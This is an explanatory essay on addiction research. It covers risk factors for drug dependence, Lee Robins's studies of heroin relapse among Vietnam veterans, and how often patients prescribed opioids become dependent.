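
Using data from the National Comorbidity Survey, Warner, Kessler and Hughes (1995) found that the demographic factors that predicted drug use differed from those that predicted dependence among users. Comparing dependent people with everyone else mixes the two. For example, Anthony and colleagues report that people earning under $20,000 a year had about twice the odds of past dependence on illicit drugs or inhalants as people earning $70,000 or more. This could be because poorer people were more likely to try drugs, more likely to become dependent once they had tried them, or both.

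*Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* measures separately how many people start using drugs and how many users develop problems. It follows adults who were interviewed twice for NESARC, three years apart. Of those who had not used illicit drugs in the year before the first interview, 4.6% were using them by the second. Of the 861 people who were using drugs without any symptoms at the first interview, 67% had stopped by the second and 19% had developed what the study calls problem use, which requires only one symptom of abuse or dependence and is a much lower threshold than dependence.

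The study gives the share of people with each risk factor in every outcome group. Turned round, those shares yield the three-year risks for people with and without the factor:

| Factor | Began using drugs: with / without | Users without symptoms who developed problems: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or sexual abuse in childhood | 6.6% / 3.1% | 24% / 13% |
| Major depression in the past year | 9.6% / 4.3% | 21% / 19% |
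| Alcohol or drug problems in the family | 5.4% / 3.5% | 20% / 17% |
| First drug use before age 14 | does not apply | 33% / 17% |

Childhood abuse is associated with about double the risk at both steps. Depression and family problems are associated with a higher risk of using drugs, but the differences in the last column for those two factors are small enough to be due to chance. "Began" is slightly imprecise, because about one in six of the non-users had used drugs before. None of these comparisons adjusts for the other factors, and children who suffer abuse often grow up with other disadvantages.

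### Age at first use

Early first use had the largest effect on later problems in that table. Such a result can be misleading in lifetime surveys, because a person who started at 13 has had more years to become dependent than someone of the same age who started at 20. Parker and Anthony (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence on extra-medical use of prescription pain relievers*, avoided this problem by following everyone's drug use over the same length of time. They used the national survey for 2002 to 2013 to estimate how many young people became dependent on opioids within 12 months of first taking prescription painkillers outside a doctor's instructions.

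Among those who first took opioids at 12 or 13, 5.1% became dependent within a year. The rate peaked at 7.4% among those who started at 14 or 15, then fell with age to 5.2%, 3.6% and finally 2.4% at ages 20 to 21. The chance of starting at all peaked later, between 16 and 19. A 14-year-old who started was about three times as likely to become dependent within a year as a 20-year-old who did. Teenagers who take opioids at 14 may differ from those who start later in ways that explain part of this gap, so this comparison doesn't show that delaying a particular teenager's first use would cut the risk by two-thirds.

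### Psychiatric illness and personality

Many studies of risk report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5% of drinkers without depression are dependent on alcohol, their odds of dependence are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If the odds ratio for depression is 3.65, the odds for drinkers with depression are 3.65 × 0.053, or about 0.19, which corresponds to a risk of about 16%.

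Cougle and colleagues found that ratio among people who had drunk alcohol in the past year. The ratios for depressive disorders were similar among users of nicotine (3.1), cannabis (3.6) and cocaine (4.0). The ratios for anxiety disorders were between 2.1 and 3.3, and those for bipolar disorder were between 3.3 and 5.4. Everyone in these comparisons used the drug, so the ratios do not merely reflect who tries it.

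These findings don't show whether depression or dependence came first. When Cougle and colleagues followed weekly drinkers who were not yet dependent, those with a depressive disorder had 1.4 times the odds of becoming dependent over the next three years, whereas the odds ratio in the earlier snapshot of weekly drinkers was 4.5. The drop suggests that much of the link arises because heavy drinking makes people depressed, or because depression persists alongside existing dependence.

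People who are dependent on one drug are also more likely to be dependent on others. Anthony and Echeagaray-Wagner calculated that about 3.4% of Americans aged 15 to 54 would have had both alcohol and tobacco dependence if the two were unrelated. In the survey, 6.9% had both, though the excess may arise because people willing to report symptoms of one are also willing to report symptoms of the other. *Investigating predictors of problematic alcohol, cannabis, and nicotine use*, a more recent study of people who used all three drugs, identified impulsivity as a common predictor. In that study, the severity of a person's cannabis dependence alone accounted for about 24% of the variation in alcohol dependence.

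### Income, education and sex

Among people who already use a drug, the link between education and dependence varies by drug. In the data from Cougle and colleagues, each extra year of schooling went with 17% lower odds of dependence among cannabis users and 9% lower odds among drinkers. At that rate, four years of university would go with about half the odds of dependence among cannabis users. Among weekly smokers, more education went with very slightly higher odds of dependence.

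People with higher incomes had lower odds of dependence on alcohol, nicotine and cannabis, but not on cocaine, for which the sample was small. Dependence can lead people to lose their jobs or cut short their education, which may explain some of these associations. Women who drank had half men's odds of alcohol dependence, but women who smoked had about 1.5 times men's odds of nicotine dependence. Kandel, Chen and Warner (1997) found that among women who used alcohol or marijuana, adolescents had a higher risk of dependence than any other age group.

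### Genes

Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to dependence by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If dependent people's identical twins are dependent more often than their fraternal twins are, genes probably account for some of the difference. Estimates for most drugs put the genetic share of the variation in risk at very roughly half. This figure describes differences between people in a particular population and does not mean that half of any one person's addiction is genetic. It could change if a drug became much cheaper or harder to get.

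Some of this inherited risk is common to several drugs. Anthony and Echeagaray-Wagner cite twin research in which the same genetic factors seem to predispose people to both alcohol and nicotine dependence. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* cites evidence that the genes involved in starting to use drugs may differ from those involved in becoming dependent. Twin studies of dependence must therefore account for whether both twins have tried the drug, since a twin who never has reveals little about the genes involved in dependence. The opioid study mentioned above links dependence to variants of one dopamine receptor gene, but claims about single genes deserve more caution because such findings have often failed to hold up in larger samples.

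### How far the risk factors go

Turner's answer to Gray relied on a designer understanding why people differ. Some of the differences exist before people take a drug, but the known risk factors are far from enough to give a designer that understanding. Among people who use drugs without symptoms, childhood abuse roughly doubles the risk of problem use. Yet about three-quarters of those who had been abused did not develop problems within three years, while 13% of those who had not been abused did.

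People who were abused as children are more likely to use drugs and also more likely to develop problems with them, so the rates among users should overstate the risk for everyone else. The rates might instead understate it if people who have watched a relative become addicted stay away from drugs, but in the three-year study people with such problems in the family were more likely to use drugs.

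Between the two NESARC samples, the share of adults who had ever used heroin rose from 0.33% to 1.6%. This allows a rough check on whether the earlier users were unusually vulnerable. If they were, the rate of problems among users should have fallen as less vulnerable people tried the drug. The rate of abuse fell by about half, but the rate of dependence hardly changed.

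## What happened to the soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam?

American soldiers in Vietnam are a better guide to how people in general respond to heroin than the few Americans who seek it out at home, because the army sent them to a country where the pure drug was cheap and easy to get. About a third of the enlisted men used it and a fifth became addicted. Only about one in eight of those who became addicted were addicted again at any time within three years of coming home.

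### How Lee Robins studied the men

In 1971 two congressmen came back from Vietnam claiming that 10–15% of servicemen there were addicted to heroin. The United States was withdrawing 200,000 troops, and President Nixon feared that the returning men would make the heroin problem in American cities much worse. He appointed Jerome Jaffe as the country's first "drug czar", and the military adopted Jaffe's proposal to test men's urine for opiates before they left Vietnam. Almost 11% of the enlisted men tested positive. They had to stay for detoxification, which delayed their return by up to two weeks, but the army did not otherwise punish them.

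Jaffe also asked Lee Robins, of Washington University in St. Louis, to find out what became of the men. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how she drew two samples from those who came home in September 1971, one a random sample of enlisted men and the other made up of men who had tested positive. The random sample shows how common heroin use and addiction were. But a random sample of 450 would contain only about 90 men who had been addicted, and if 5% of them relapsed, the relapse rate would depend on four or five people. The second sample supplied many more men at high risk.

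Interviewers questioned about 900 men 8 to 12 months after their return, and 92% of the men also gave a urine sample. *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* (Robins, Helzer and colleagues, 1998; first published in 1977) reports on follow-up interviews in late 1974 with 617 of the veterans, whose average age was then 24. Interviewers also questioned 284 men of the same age who had been eligible for the draft but had not served. They reached at least 94% of the men they sought in each round, so missing men probably distorted the results less than is usual in surveys of heroin users.

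### Heroin use in Vietnam

In the random sample, 34% of the men had used heroin in Vietnam, 38% had used opium and 43% had used at least one of the two. Most users smoked heroin in cigarettes (67%) or sniffed it (24%), and 9% injected it. They told interviewers they wanted to get high, or to cope with boredom, homesickness and bad sleep. Most used it less than daily and for less than a year.

About 20% of all the men became addicted. Robins relied on whether men described themselves as addicted, supported by their reports of prolonged heavy use and severe withdrawal symptoms lasting more than two days. This is a stricter standard than frequent heroin use, but withdrawal is weak evidence of dependence, so some of these men may never have lost control of their use. If many of them hadn't, the 20% figure is too high and the later recovery looks more remarkable than it was.

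Bryan Caplan's *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*, an economist's blog post that quotes the three-year paper at length, reports that 85% of the men were offered heroin, often soon after they arrived. About 35% tried it, so about three in five of those offered it turned it down. But 54% of those who tried it became addicted, as did 73% of those who used it at least five times.

These rates help with the problem of selection into exposure. In the US surveys, roughly a quarter of the few people who had tried heroin had become dependent. Addiction was about twice as common among the much broader group who tried it in Vietnam, though it should have been less common if heroin's usual users were unusually vulnerable. The definitions differ, and the drug was far purer in Vietnam, so the comparison can't show that vulnerability makes no difference. But it does show that people who aren't typical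 heroin users can still easily become addicted, which is evidence against the idea that only an unusual minority respond strongly to a powerful reinforcer.

### The figures for 1,000 men

People who cite the study often say that either 1% or 5% of the soldiers became addicted again. Both figures are right because they count the same men against different totals. Out of 1,000 enlisted men, about 200 became addicted in Vietnam, and about 10 were addicted during their first year at home. Those 10 are 1% of the 1,000 and 5% of the 200.

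| | Men out of 1,000 | Usual percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 340 | 34% of all men |
| Became addicted in Vietnam | 200 | 20% of all men |
| Tested positive on departure | almost 110 | almost 11% of all men |
| Used heroin in the first year home | 100 | 10% of all men |
| Addicted in the first year home | about 10 | 1% of all men, 5% of the formerly addicted |
| Formerly addicted and used narcotics again within three years | nearly 100 | nearly half of the formerly addicted |
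| Formerly addicted and addicted again within three years | 24 | 12% of the formerly addicted |

The 5% rate is the better measure of relapse. The denominator of the 1% rate includes 800 men who had never been addicted, most of whom had never taken heroin, so that rate would be low even if a large share of the addicted men had relapsed.

Accounts of the three-year results conflict. Hall and Weier write that 5% of veterans had been addicted at some point in the three years, which would be 50 men in 1,000. But Robins and her colleagues reported addiction in 1% of the sample in the first year and 2% in the second or third, which adds up to at most 3%, or 30 men in 1,000. That total is enough to include the 24 men who relapsed and a few who first became addicted at home. Hall and Weier probably took the first-year rate among formerly addicted men and applied it to all veterans over three years.

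Robins's encyclopedia entry *Vietnam* has a similar problem. It reports that 12% of addicted men relapsed in the first year, which would be 24 men in 1,000, more than twice as many as the interviews found. The 12% makes sense only as a figure for all three years.

### Using heroin again without becoming addicted

Nearly half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam took narcotics again after they came home, but about three-quarters of those who did so did not become addicted again. Robins and colleagues concluded that people who had been dependent on heroin could often return to it without becoming dependent again. Many clinicians at the time would have expected a single dose to bring the addiction back.

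Regular use was far more dangerous. About a quarter of the formerly addicted men, or 50 in the example, went back to using heroin regularly, and about half of those became addicted again. The proportion was similar in the first year, when about 2% of all veterans used heroin more than once a week for over a month and about 1% were addicted. Recovered men were therefore still vulnerable to addiction, and most of the veterans avoided it at home because they used heroin rarely or never.

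This fits Byrnes's view that repeated contact with a reward makes an agent want it above all else. But men who were already more vulnerable may have been more likely to use heroin regularly.

Among formerly addicted men who had taken no narcotics for two years, a quarter told Robins they had felt like taking some, and only 4% reported a real craving. These figures leave out men whose cravings had led them to use again, so they don't measure how often addicted men had cravings after their return. They do show that many formerly addicted men could live for years without a strong urge to return to the drug.

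Heroin also did not replace other drugs. Veterans who had been addicted to it in the previous two years had used an average of 10.4 of the 20 other drugs on the interviewers' list, compared with 7.9 among less regular heroin users. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's description of addiction as the pursuit of a single goal does not fit these men well, unless the goal was intoxication in general.

### Who became addicted, and who relapsed

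The men most likely to become addicted in Vietnam had already used opiates before they joined the army, usually as cough syrup containing codeine. Opiate use was most common among men from large cities who had less education and whose families had histories of drug use and crime. Men were more likely to relapse after the war if they had used opiates or a lot of other illicit drugs before their service, or if they had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, especially by injection.

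*Post-Vietnam heroin use and injection by returning US veterans* (2003) reanalysed data on 374 men who had used heroin in Vietnam to find what predicted later injection. The predictors included early opiate use, antisocial behaviour, having friends who used drugs before service, and living on the east or west coast. Among the men who returned to heroin, living on a coast and having used other illegal drugs before service still predicted injection, and black veterans were less likely to inject than others.

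Heroin users also had more social problems, such as crime and unemployment, than other veterans, but much of the difference came from their lives before Vietnam. Robins's group used facts about each man's youth to estimate how many of seven problems he would probably have had anyway. Regular heroin users had 0.9 more problems than predicted, regular barbiturate users 1.1 more and regular amphetamine users 1.3 more. Occasional heroin use added no problems. Without the adjustment, heroin looked worse than the other two drugs because the men who used it had been in more trouble to begin with.

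### Why did most of them stop?

Heroin use fell sharply when the men came home, but they kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates. Any explanation therefore has to account for why heroin was different. The end of the war, the change of scenery and growing older would probably have affected their use of the other drugs too.

Soldiers generally took heroin behind the lines or on leave, rather than in the field, and they talked more about boredom than about fear. This counts against the popular explanation that they used it because of combat stress, although *Drugs, Vietnam, and the Vietnam veteran* (1976) lists soldiers' need to medicate themselves under stress as a major cause of drug use, along with looser taboos at home and low prices. Leaving the war probably helped men who had used heroin to pass the time or to sleep, but it doesn't explain why they gave up heroin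 and kept using the other drugs.

Another explanation is that soldiers who flew home left nearly all their heroin cues in Vietnam. Cues are the people, places and objects that a user associates with a drug, and they can trigger an urge to take it. A patient who leaves a clinic usually goes back to the street where he bought his drugs. This difference could explain why so few abstinent men reported cravings. In *The “Lee Robins Study” and Its Legacy, Part Two*, Bergen-Cico argues that surroundings are critical. Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, presents the low relapse rates alongside brain-imaging research on such cues. But men who smoked cannabis in Vietnam also left their cues there, though they would have met plenty of new ones in the United States.

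Price and purity are better candidates, because they changed much more for heroin. Hall and Weier put the purity of heroin at about 90% in Vietnam and under 10% in the United States. A day's supply of the pure drug cost $6 in Vietnam, while a single street bag cost $20 in the United States. Most veterans said that heroin was easy to get where they lived, so they did not stop for lack of a supplier. But they might still have decided that it wasn't worth the money.

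Smoking works well when heroin is pure and cheap, but American heroin was weak and expensive, so injection was the most efficient way to take it. Most of the men had never injected. According to the 2003 reanalysis, most of those who used heroin more than five times after coming home had tried injecting it. Many of the others may have stopped when the next step would have been to inject.

The veterans said they stayed away from heroin mainly because they feared addiction, damage to their health and arrest, and their friends and family strongly disapproved. In Vietnam, their families had been thousands of miles away, and *Vietnam: Drug Use in*, another encyclopedia entry, reports that most drug users received little or no discipline. Nine in ten veterans, including those who had used heroin, said heroin had done more harm in Vietnam than any other drug. Only 4% wanted narcotics legalised or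 penalties for them reduced, although half wanted marijuana legalised.

These answers support Turner and Byrnes's view that people's existing values keep them away from drugs. But many of the same men had taken heroin a few months earlier, when they presumably cared about much the same things. Either they had learned from experience what heroin does, or their values protected them only when the drug was also expensive, illegal and unwelcome at home. If the second explanation is right, existing values are a weaker defence than Turner's account of the woman and her dog suggests.

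Some of the men replaced heroin with alcohol. About a quarter had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam. That fell to a sixth during their service, when many were too young to drink legally and the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Heavy drinkers in Vietnam were less likely to use heroin, and heroin users tended to drink little. After the men came home, they used less heroin and drank more. Three years later, more than a third of the veterans had serious problems with alcohol. These problems were especially common among former heroin users, some of whom had gone back to a drinking habit that predated their heroin use.

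The departure test may also have helped by making men stop before they went home. At least 90 of the 200 addicted men in the example must have tested negative, since fewer than 110 men tested positive. Some had probably given up heroin months earlier, and others could have stopped for a few days to catch their flight. Detoxification alone does not explain why they stayed off heroin afterwards. Treatment had no consistent effect either, according to figures from Robins's first report cited in Waldorf and Biernacki's *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction*. Among men who had been dependent and tested positive on departure, 37% of the treated and 49% of the untreated were "drug positive" at the interview. Among dependent men whom the test had missed, 48% of the treated and 24% of the untreated were. "Drug positive" must cover more than opiates, since only 1% of the veterans tested positive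 for those.

Price, purity, the need to inject and other people's disapproval therefore explain the pattern best. Robins's data can't separate their effects, because all four changed at once when the soldiers went home.

### Robins's answers to her critics

Many people did not believe the results. Newspapers had described an "addicted army", and in follow-up studies of treated heroin addicts in the United States, more than 90% had relapsed within a year. Some critics accused Robins of taking part in a cover-up, but an investigative journalist looked for fraud and found none.

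The veterans were probably truthful about their drug use. Robins identified each interview by a random number, sent the interviews abroad for a second number and kept the two lists in different countries, so that nobody in either country could connect a man to his answers. Among men whose military records showed drug use, 97% admitted it to the interviewer. Urine tests after the men's return generally agreed with what they said. These tests detect only recent use, so a man could have hidden an addiction that had ended months before the interview. But it would have been odd for so many to admit being addicted in Vietnam and then lie about being addicted at home.

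A more serious objection was that the soldiers were a special case whose recovery had little relevance to anyone else. Robins complained in 1993 that people were still dismissing the study for this reason. She had some evidence against the objection from the 1960s, when she interviewed 235 black men who had grown up in St. Louis. Of the 22 who had ever been addicted to heroin, only 4 had used it in the past year. These men had not been flown out of a war zone, so a sudden change of country can't be necessary for recovery. But 22 men are a small group, and people can relapse after a year without heroin.

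Waldorf and Biernacki accept that the Vietnam study is the best evidence of recovery without treatment, partly because of the urine tests. But they warn against applying it to the typical American addict, who injected heroin and kept living in the same place. The soldiers' recovery shows that addiction can end quickly after a year or less of smoking a cheap drug in a foreign country, but we can't infer from it how often addiction would end after ten years of injecting at home.

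The second round of interviews also included civilians, whose addiction rates can be compared with the soldiers' to examine whether sending men to Vietnam left more of them addicted. In the second and third years after the war, addiction was not significantly more common among men the army had drafted than among men who had qualified for the draft but had not served. But if 2% of the 284 civilians were addicted, that is only about six men, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

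### Why clinics saw so many relapses

A small number of the men who became addicted again at home went into treatment, and about two-thirds of them relapsed. Hall and Weier note that this rate was as high as that of addicts treated at the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, so the Vietnam veterans were not unusually easy to treat. Most of the veterans who had been addicted stopped without help, and those who came for treatment were the ones who had been unable to stop on their own.

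Suppose 6 of the 24 relapsed men in the example enter a clinic and 4 of them relapse after treatment. The doctors there see a relapse rate of 67%. They never meet the 176 men who had been addicted in Vietnam and didn't become addicted again, so they may conclude that heroin addiction is nearly always permanent. The clinic's records could be accurate and still give a false idea of what usually happens to people who become addicted.

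Waldorf and Biernacki describe a survey of 2,510 American men in 1974–1975 that had a similar result. Among men who had used heroin, 65% of those who had received treatment were still using it, compared with 27% of those who had not. This difference doesn't show that treatment did harm, because the treated group had more serious problems from the start. Half of the heavy users had been in treatment, compared with 13% of heroin users overall.

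Studies of people in treatment can also mislead about why people take a drug. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* (1979) surveyed veterans as they applied for treatment. Those who had been in Vietnam often blamed their service for their drug use, and usually mentioned relief from fear and the tensions of war. In Robins's broader sample, men talked about getting high, boredom and homesickness. Fear may produce addictions that last longer, or men who are still addicted years later and have to explain this to a clinic may be more likely to think of the war.

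*Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* argues that clinicians' views of addiction come largely from the patients who keep returning. The patients on Mir-Montazeri's ward may also not be typical of people with addictions.

### The next 25 years

Rumi Price and colleagues at Washington University surveyed 839 of the veterans and civilians again in 1996–1997, when most were in their forties or fifties. Drug use had generally fallen, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Vietnam-Era Drug Problems Last for Decades, Study Finds* (2001), but 9% of the whole group were using opiates, 9% cocaine and 18% marijuana.

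Men who had tested positive in Vietnam made up 323 of the 839, or 39%, compared with almost 11% of all enlisted men, so these rates don't apply to veterans in general. PsychiatryOnline does not divide the opiate users by group. If all of them had tested positive in Vietnam, they would be about 23% of that group, and the share would be lower if any had not. The survey also counted use rather than addiction, and it could not include men who had died.

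The men who had used drugs in Vietnam used more drugs afterwards than other veterans or civilians did. Since 1972, 45% of them had taken cocaine at least five times, compared with 14% of the other veterans, who had tested negative, and 13% of the civilians. For marijuana the figures were 72%, 37% and 26%. The veterans who had tested negative used cocaine at about the same rate as civilians, which suggests that being in Vietnam did not by itself lead to cocaine use. The higher rate among the drug users could be an effect of their heroin use, or both could have the same causes.

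On average, 11 years passed between a man's first use of opiates and the last time he stopped. That is much longer than Robins's reports of quick recovery suggest, but a man who used heroin in 1971 and again in 1982 could have spent most of the years between without it. Many men had trouble giving up other drugs, and 67% of those who tried to quit stimulants failed, as did 52% of those who tried to quit marijuana. Most of the men who tried to stop using drugs did not go to a treatment programme.

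### Choice, circumstance or disease?

Caplan takes the veterans as evidence that addiction is a choice. In his view, they stopped because they no longer wanted heroin, and the few who became addicted again chose badly. He also points out that almost half used heroin again after coming home, contrary to the popular story that nearly all of them quit for good as soon as they returned. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* similarly argues from the 5% relapse rate that addiction is at least partly voluntary.

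Readers of Caplan's post replied that heroin was illegal, frowned upon and harder to find in the United States. Filter's *Vietnam Vets Proved That Addiction Is a Product of Life Circumstances* makes circumstances the main explanation. Explanations based on choice and on circumstances are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. If heroin becomes more expensive and a man's wife threatens to leave him over it, he may choose to stop because of those changes.

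They do disagree about what would have happened had the men stayed in Vietnam. If addiction is mainly a choice, many should have been able to stop there too, even with pure heroin for sale at $6 a day. The departure test is the closest thing to evidence. Some addicted men probably stopped for long enough to pass it, with a flight home as the reward. But going a few days without heroin is much easier than going a year, and nobody followed a group of addicted soldiers who stayed.

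The findings are hardest to fit with the idea that addiction is usually a lifelong disease. *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, which defends the disease view, responds to such evidence by arguing that some people appear to recover only because the diagnosis is unreliable. This argument has some force here because Robins gave so much weight to withdrawal. But it could explain most of the result only if a large majority of the 200 men were wrong when they called themselves addicted. The disease view fits the minority better, particularly those who relapsed even after treatment.

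## How often do patients given opioids become dependent?

Most patients who take a prescribed opioid do not become dependent on it. Among those who take one for months, roughly 1% to 6% develop a moderate or severe opioid use disorder within a year, depending on how researchers count the symptoms. The risk after a short course appears lower but is harder to estimate.

The soldiers in Vietnam were offered heroin, but each man decided whether to try it. A patient with a broken leg takes an opioid because a doctor prescribes it, so curiosity and appetite for risk matter much less. Patients who take opioids are therefore less self-selected than soldiers who tried heroin, but they are still not a random sample. Doctors decide who gets opioids and for how long, some patients ask for them, and others don't take the pills they are prescribed. People with long-lasting pain also differ from everyone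 else. The FDA (2025), the US medicines regulator, reports that among patients who had recently started long-term opioid treatment, 29% in one group and 34% in another had a past disorder involving alcohol or a drug other than opioids and nicotine.

### The 1980 letter

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University about 39,946 hospital patients. About a third of them had received narcotics, as Becker explains in a *BMJ* editorial. According to *Looking Back, Moving Forward in Pain Medicine*, 11,882 patients received at least one opioid, and only four with no history of addiction became addicted, or about one in 3,000. In a passage that Becker's Hospital Review quotes, Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in hospital patients who had never been addicted.

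These patients were in hospital only briefly, so someone who became addicted a month after going home would not have appeared in the records. David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out missed cases. The letter therefore gives the rate at which hospitals recorded addiction, and that rate can't be applied to people who take opioids at home for years for back pain.

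Many later writers used it as if it did. Juurlink and his colleagues found 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% cited it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, when the slow-release painkiller OxyContin came on the market. One writer claimed that pain patients with no history of drug abuse were at no risk. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets* reports that Jick came to regret the letter's influence. The journal eventually attached a warning to the letter.

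Juurlink's team believes that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries. US pharmacies filled about 112 million opioid prescriptions in 1992 and 263 million in 2012 (FDA briefing, 2025). A count of citations can't show how much of that rise was due to the letter. Manufacturers were also promoting opioids heavily, and the FDA warned some of them about their advertising.

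### What counts as a bad outcome?

A woman who has taken the same dose of oxycodone for her arthritis for two years is a continuing user. She is almost certainly also physically dependent, meaning she would fall ill if she stopped suddenly. If she takes an extra tablet after a painful night, she has misused the drug, which the FDA defines as taking it for a medical purpose in a way her doctor did not direct. If she takes one to feel relaxed or high, the FDA calls that abuse. None of this is enough by itself for a diagnosis of opioid use disorder.

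Continued use is the easiest of these to measure because pharmacies keep records, but it is the furthest from what most people mean by addiction.

### How many patients keep taking opioids?

Shah, Hayes and Martin (2017), in *Characteristics of Initial Prescription Episodes and Likelihood of Long-Term Opioid Use*, examined the records of American adults without cancer who received an opioid after a period without any. There were nearly 1.3 million of them, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. CNN (2017) reports the chance that a patient was still using opioids a year later:

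| Length of first course | Still using after a year |
|---|---|
| One day | 6% |
| Eight days or more | 13.5% |
| 31 days or more | 29.9% |

JUCM, a journal for urgent-care doctors, reports from the same research that 2.6% of all the patients used opioids for longer than a year. This seems to conflict with the 6% for the lowest-risk group, since the overall rate can't be lower than the rate in that group. One likely reason is that many patients' records ended before the year was up. Those patients lower a simple percentage, but survival analysis, the method behind the lifetime rates given earlier, allows for them. The 6% probably also covers everyone who took an opioid for at least a day, not only those who stopped after one day.

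Lasting pain also helps explain the steep rise with the length of the first course. A doctor who expects a patient's pain to last will prescribe more pills, and a patient whose pain does last will still need them a year later. According to JUCM, the research did not account for the cause or intensity of the pain. Some of the difference between 6% and 30% must come from differences in patients' pain, but these records don't show how much.

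Studying surgical patients helps separate dependence from continued treatment of pain, because pain from an operation usually fades within weeks. *New Persistent Opioid Use After Minor and Major Surgical Procedures in US Adults* (Brummett et al., 2017) reports on 36,177 people who had not been taking opioids before their operations. Between three and six months afterwards, 5.9% of minor-surgery patients and 6.5% of major-surgery patients filled another opioid prescription, compared with 0.4% of a group that had no operation. Major surgery generally hurts more and for longer, so the similar rates after minor and major surgery suggest that pain from the operation was not the main reason patients continued.

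Far fewer surgical patients receive a diagnosis. *Postsurgical Prescriptions for Opioid Naive Patients* (Brat et al., 2018) used the insurance records of about a million people and found that 0.6% were later diagnosed with opioid dependence, abuse or overdose. Each refill was associated with a 44% higher rate of these diagnoses, and each extra week of use with a rate about 20% higher. Longer use may well be more dangerous, but patients who are already developing a problem are also more likely to ask for a refill.

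### Patients who happen to see different doctors

Emergency departments provide conditions closer to an experiment. Patients there generally see whichever doctor is free, and some doctors prescribe opioids much more readily than others. If the patients of frequent and infrequent prescribers are otherwise alike, a later difference between the two groups should be due to their doctors.

In *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) applied this idea to patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, by comparing doctors within the same hospital. The most frequent prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of their patients and the least frequent to 7.3%. Over the following year, 1.51% of the patients seen by the most frequent prescribers received at least six months' supply of opioids, compared with 1.16%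 of those seen by the least frequent.

Per 10,000 patients in each group, the frequent prescribers thus wrote about 1,680 more opioid prescriptions, and 35 more of their patients became long-term users. That is one additional long-term user for every 48 additional prescriptions, or about 2%. Many patients who continue after a first prescription would presumably have ended up on opioids anyway, because they would have seen another doctor about their pain.

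The calculation assumes that the two kinds of doctor affect long-term use only through their opioid prescriptions. It would be wrong if, for example, frequent prescribers were also worse at treating whatever caused the pain. Six months' supply also indicates continued use, not necessarily addiction, and may have been good treatment for some of these patients. *Pathways into Opioid Dependence* (Eichmeyer and Zhang, 2022) used the same kind of comparison for US veterans and found that an opioid prescription from an emergency department also made a later diagnosis of opioid use disorder more likely. A prescription can therefore cause addiction in people who would not otherwise have developed it, even if rarely.

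### Why reviews disagree

Reviews that pool studies of addiction in patients have reported rates that differ more than thirtyfold. An early review by Noble, Treadwell and colleagues covered 26 studies and found signs of addiction in 0.27% of participants, according to *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy?*. Vowles and colleagues pooled 38 studies of patients with chronic pain and found addiction in nearly 10% and misuse in 20% to 30%, as reported in Healio's *Systematic review reveals significant variability among opioid use rates* (2015).

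Noble's group relied on one randomised trial and 25 trials without a control group, and rated the evidence as weak. Researchers running trials often exclude people with a history of drug problems, and those measuring pain relief may not check carefully for addiction. Vowles's group, in contrast, selected studies whose summaries mentioned misuse, addiction or something similar, so most of the researchers had looked for these problems.

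*Incidence of iatrogenic opioid dependence or abuse in patients with pain* (2018), a meta-analysis, puts the rate between these two, at 4.7%. "Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment, and incidence means new cases. Prevalence counts everyone who has the condition at a given time, including people who were addicted before they saw the doctor, so it is an unreliable guide to how often prescriptions cause dependence.

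A later review by Thomas and colleagues covered 148 studies but did not settle the question. The smallest study had 15 patients and the largest had more than 2.3 million. The studies' results varied so much that the University of Bristol's *Prescription painkiller misuse and addiction are widespread in chronic pain patients* advises caution in interpreting them. An average of such varied results depends heavily on which studies are included.

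Insurance records tend to give low figures. *Risk Factors for Opioid Use Disorders in Adult Postsurgical Patients* describes a study by Edlund and colleagues (2010) of people who had been taking opioids for more than 90 days. Of the 36,605 with commercial insurance, 1,188 (3.2%) had a diagnosis of opioid abuse or dependence. Of the 9,651 on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, 2.9% did. Such records miss patients whose doctors did not notice the problem or did not want to write it down. They can also overcount, when a doctor records "dependence" for a patient who would merely have withdrawal symptoms if they stopped.

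### One group of patients, six rates

The best evidence on how much definitions matter comes from research that the FDA required of the companies making slow-release opioids. The agency decided in 2013 that it needed better estimates of the risks of long-term treatment. Researchers recruited patients from 10 US sites between 2017 and 2021, interviewed them at the start and after a year, and gave them questionnaires on misuse and abuse every three months in between.

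One of the two groups consisted of 978 people who had recently started a slow-release opioid. Within the year, 22.8% of those who had not been misusing their medicine began to do so, and 9.4% of those who had not been abusing it began to. For opioid use disorder, the FDA gives rates at three levels of severity under two definitions, all for the same 850 patients:

| Severity | Standard criteria | Criteria adjusted for pain |
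|---|---|---|
| Any (two or more symptoms) | 22.5% (191 people) | 8.4% (71 people) |
| Moderate or severe (four or more) | 5.8% (49 people) | 1.4% (12 people) |
| Severe (six or more) | 1.1% (9 people) | 0.4% (3 people) |

The number of new cases is 191 or 3, depending on the definition. Neither definition counts tolerance or withdrawal in patients who take their medicine as prescribed, and almost everyone would have qualified if physical dependence had been enough.

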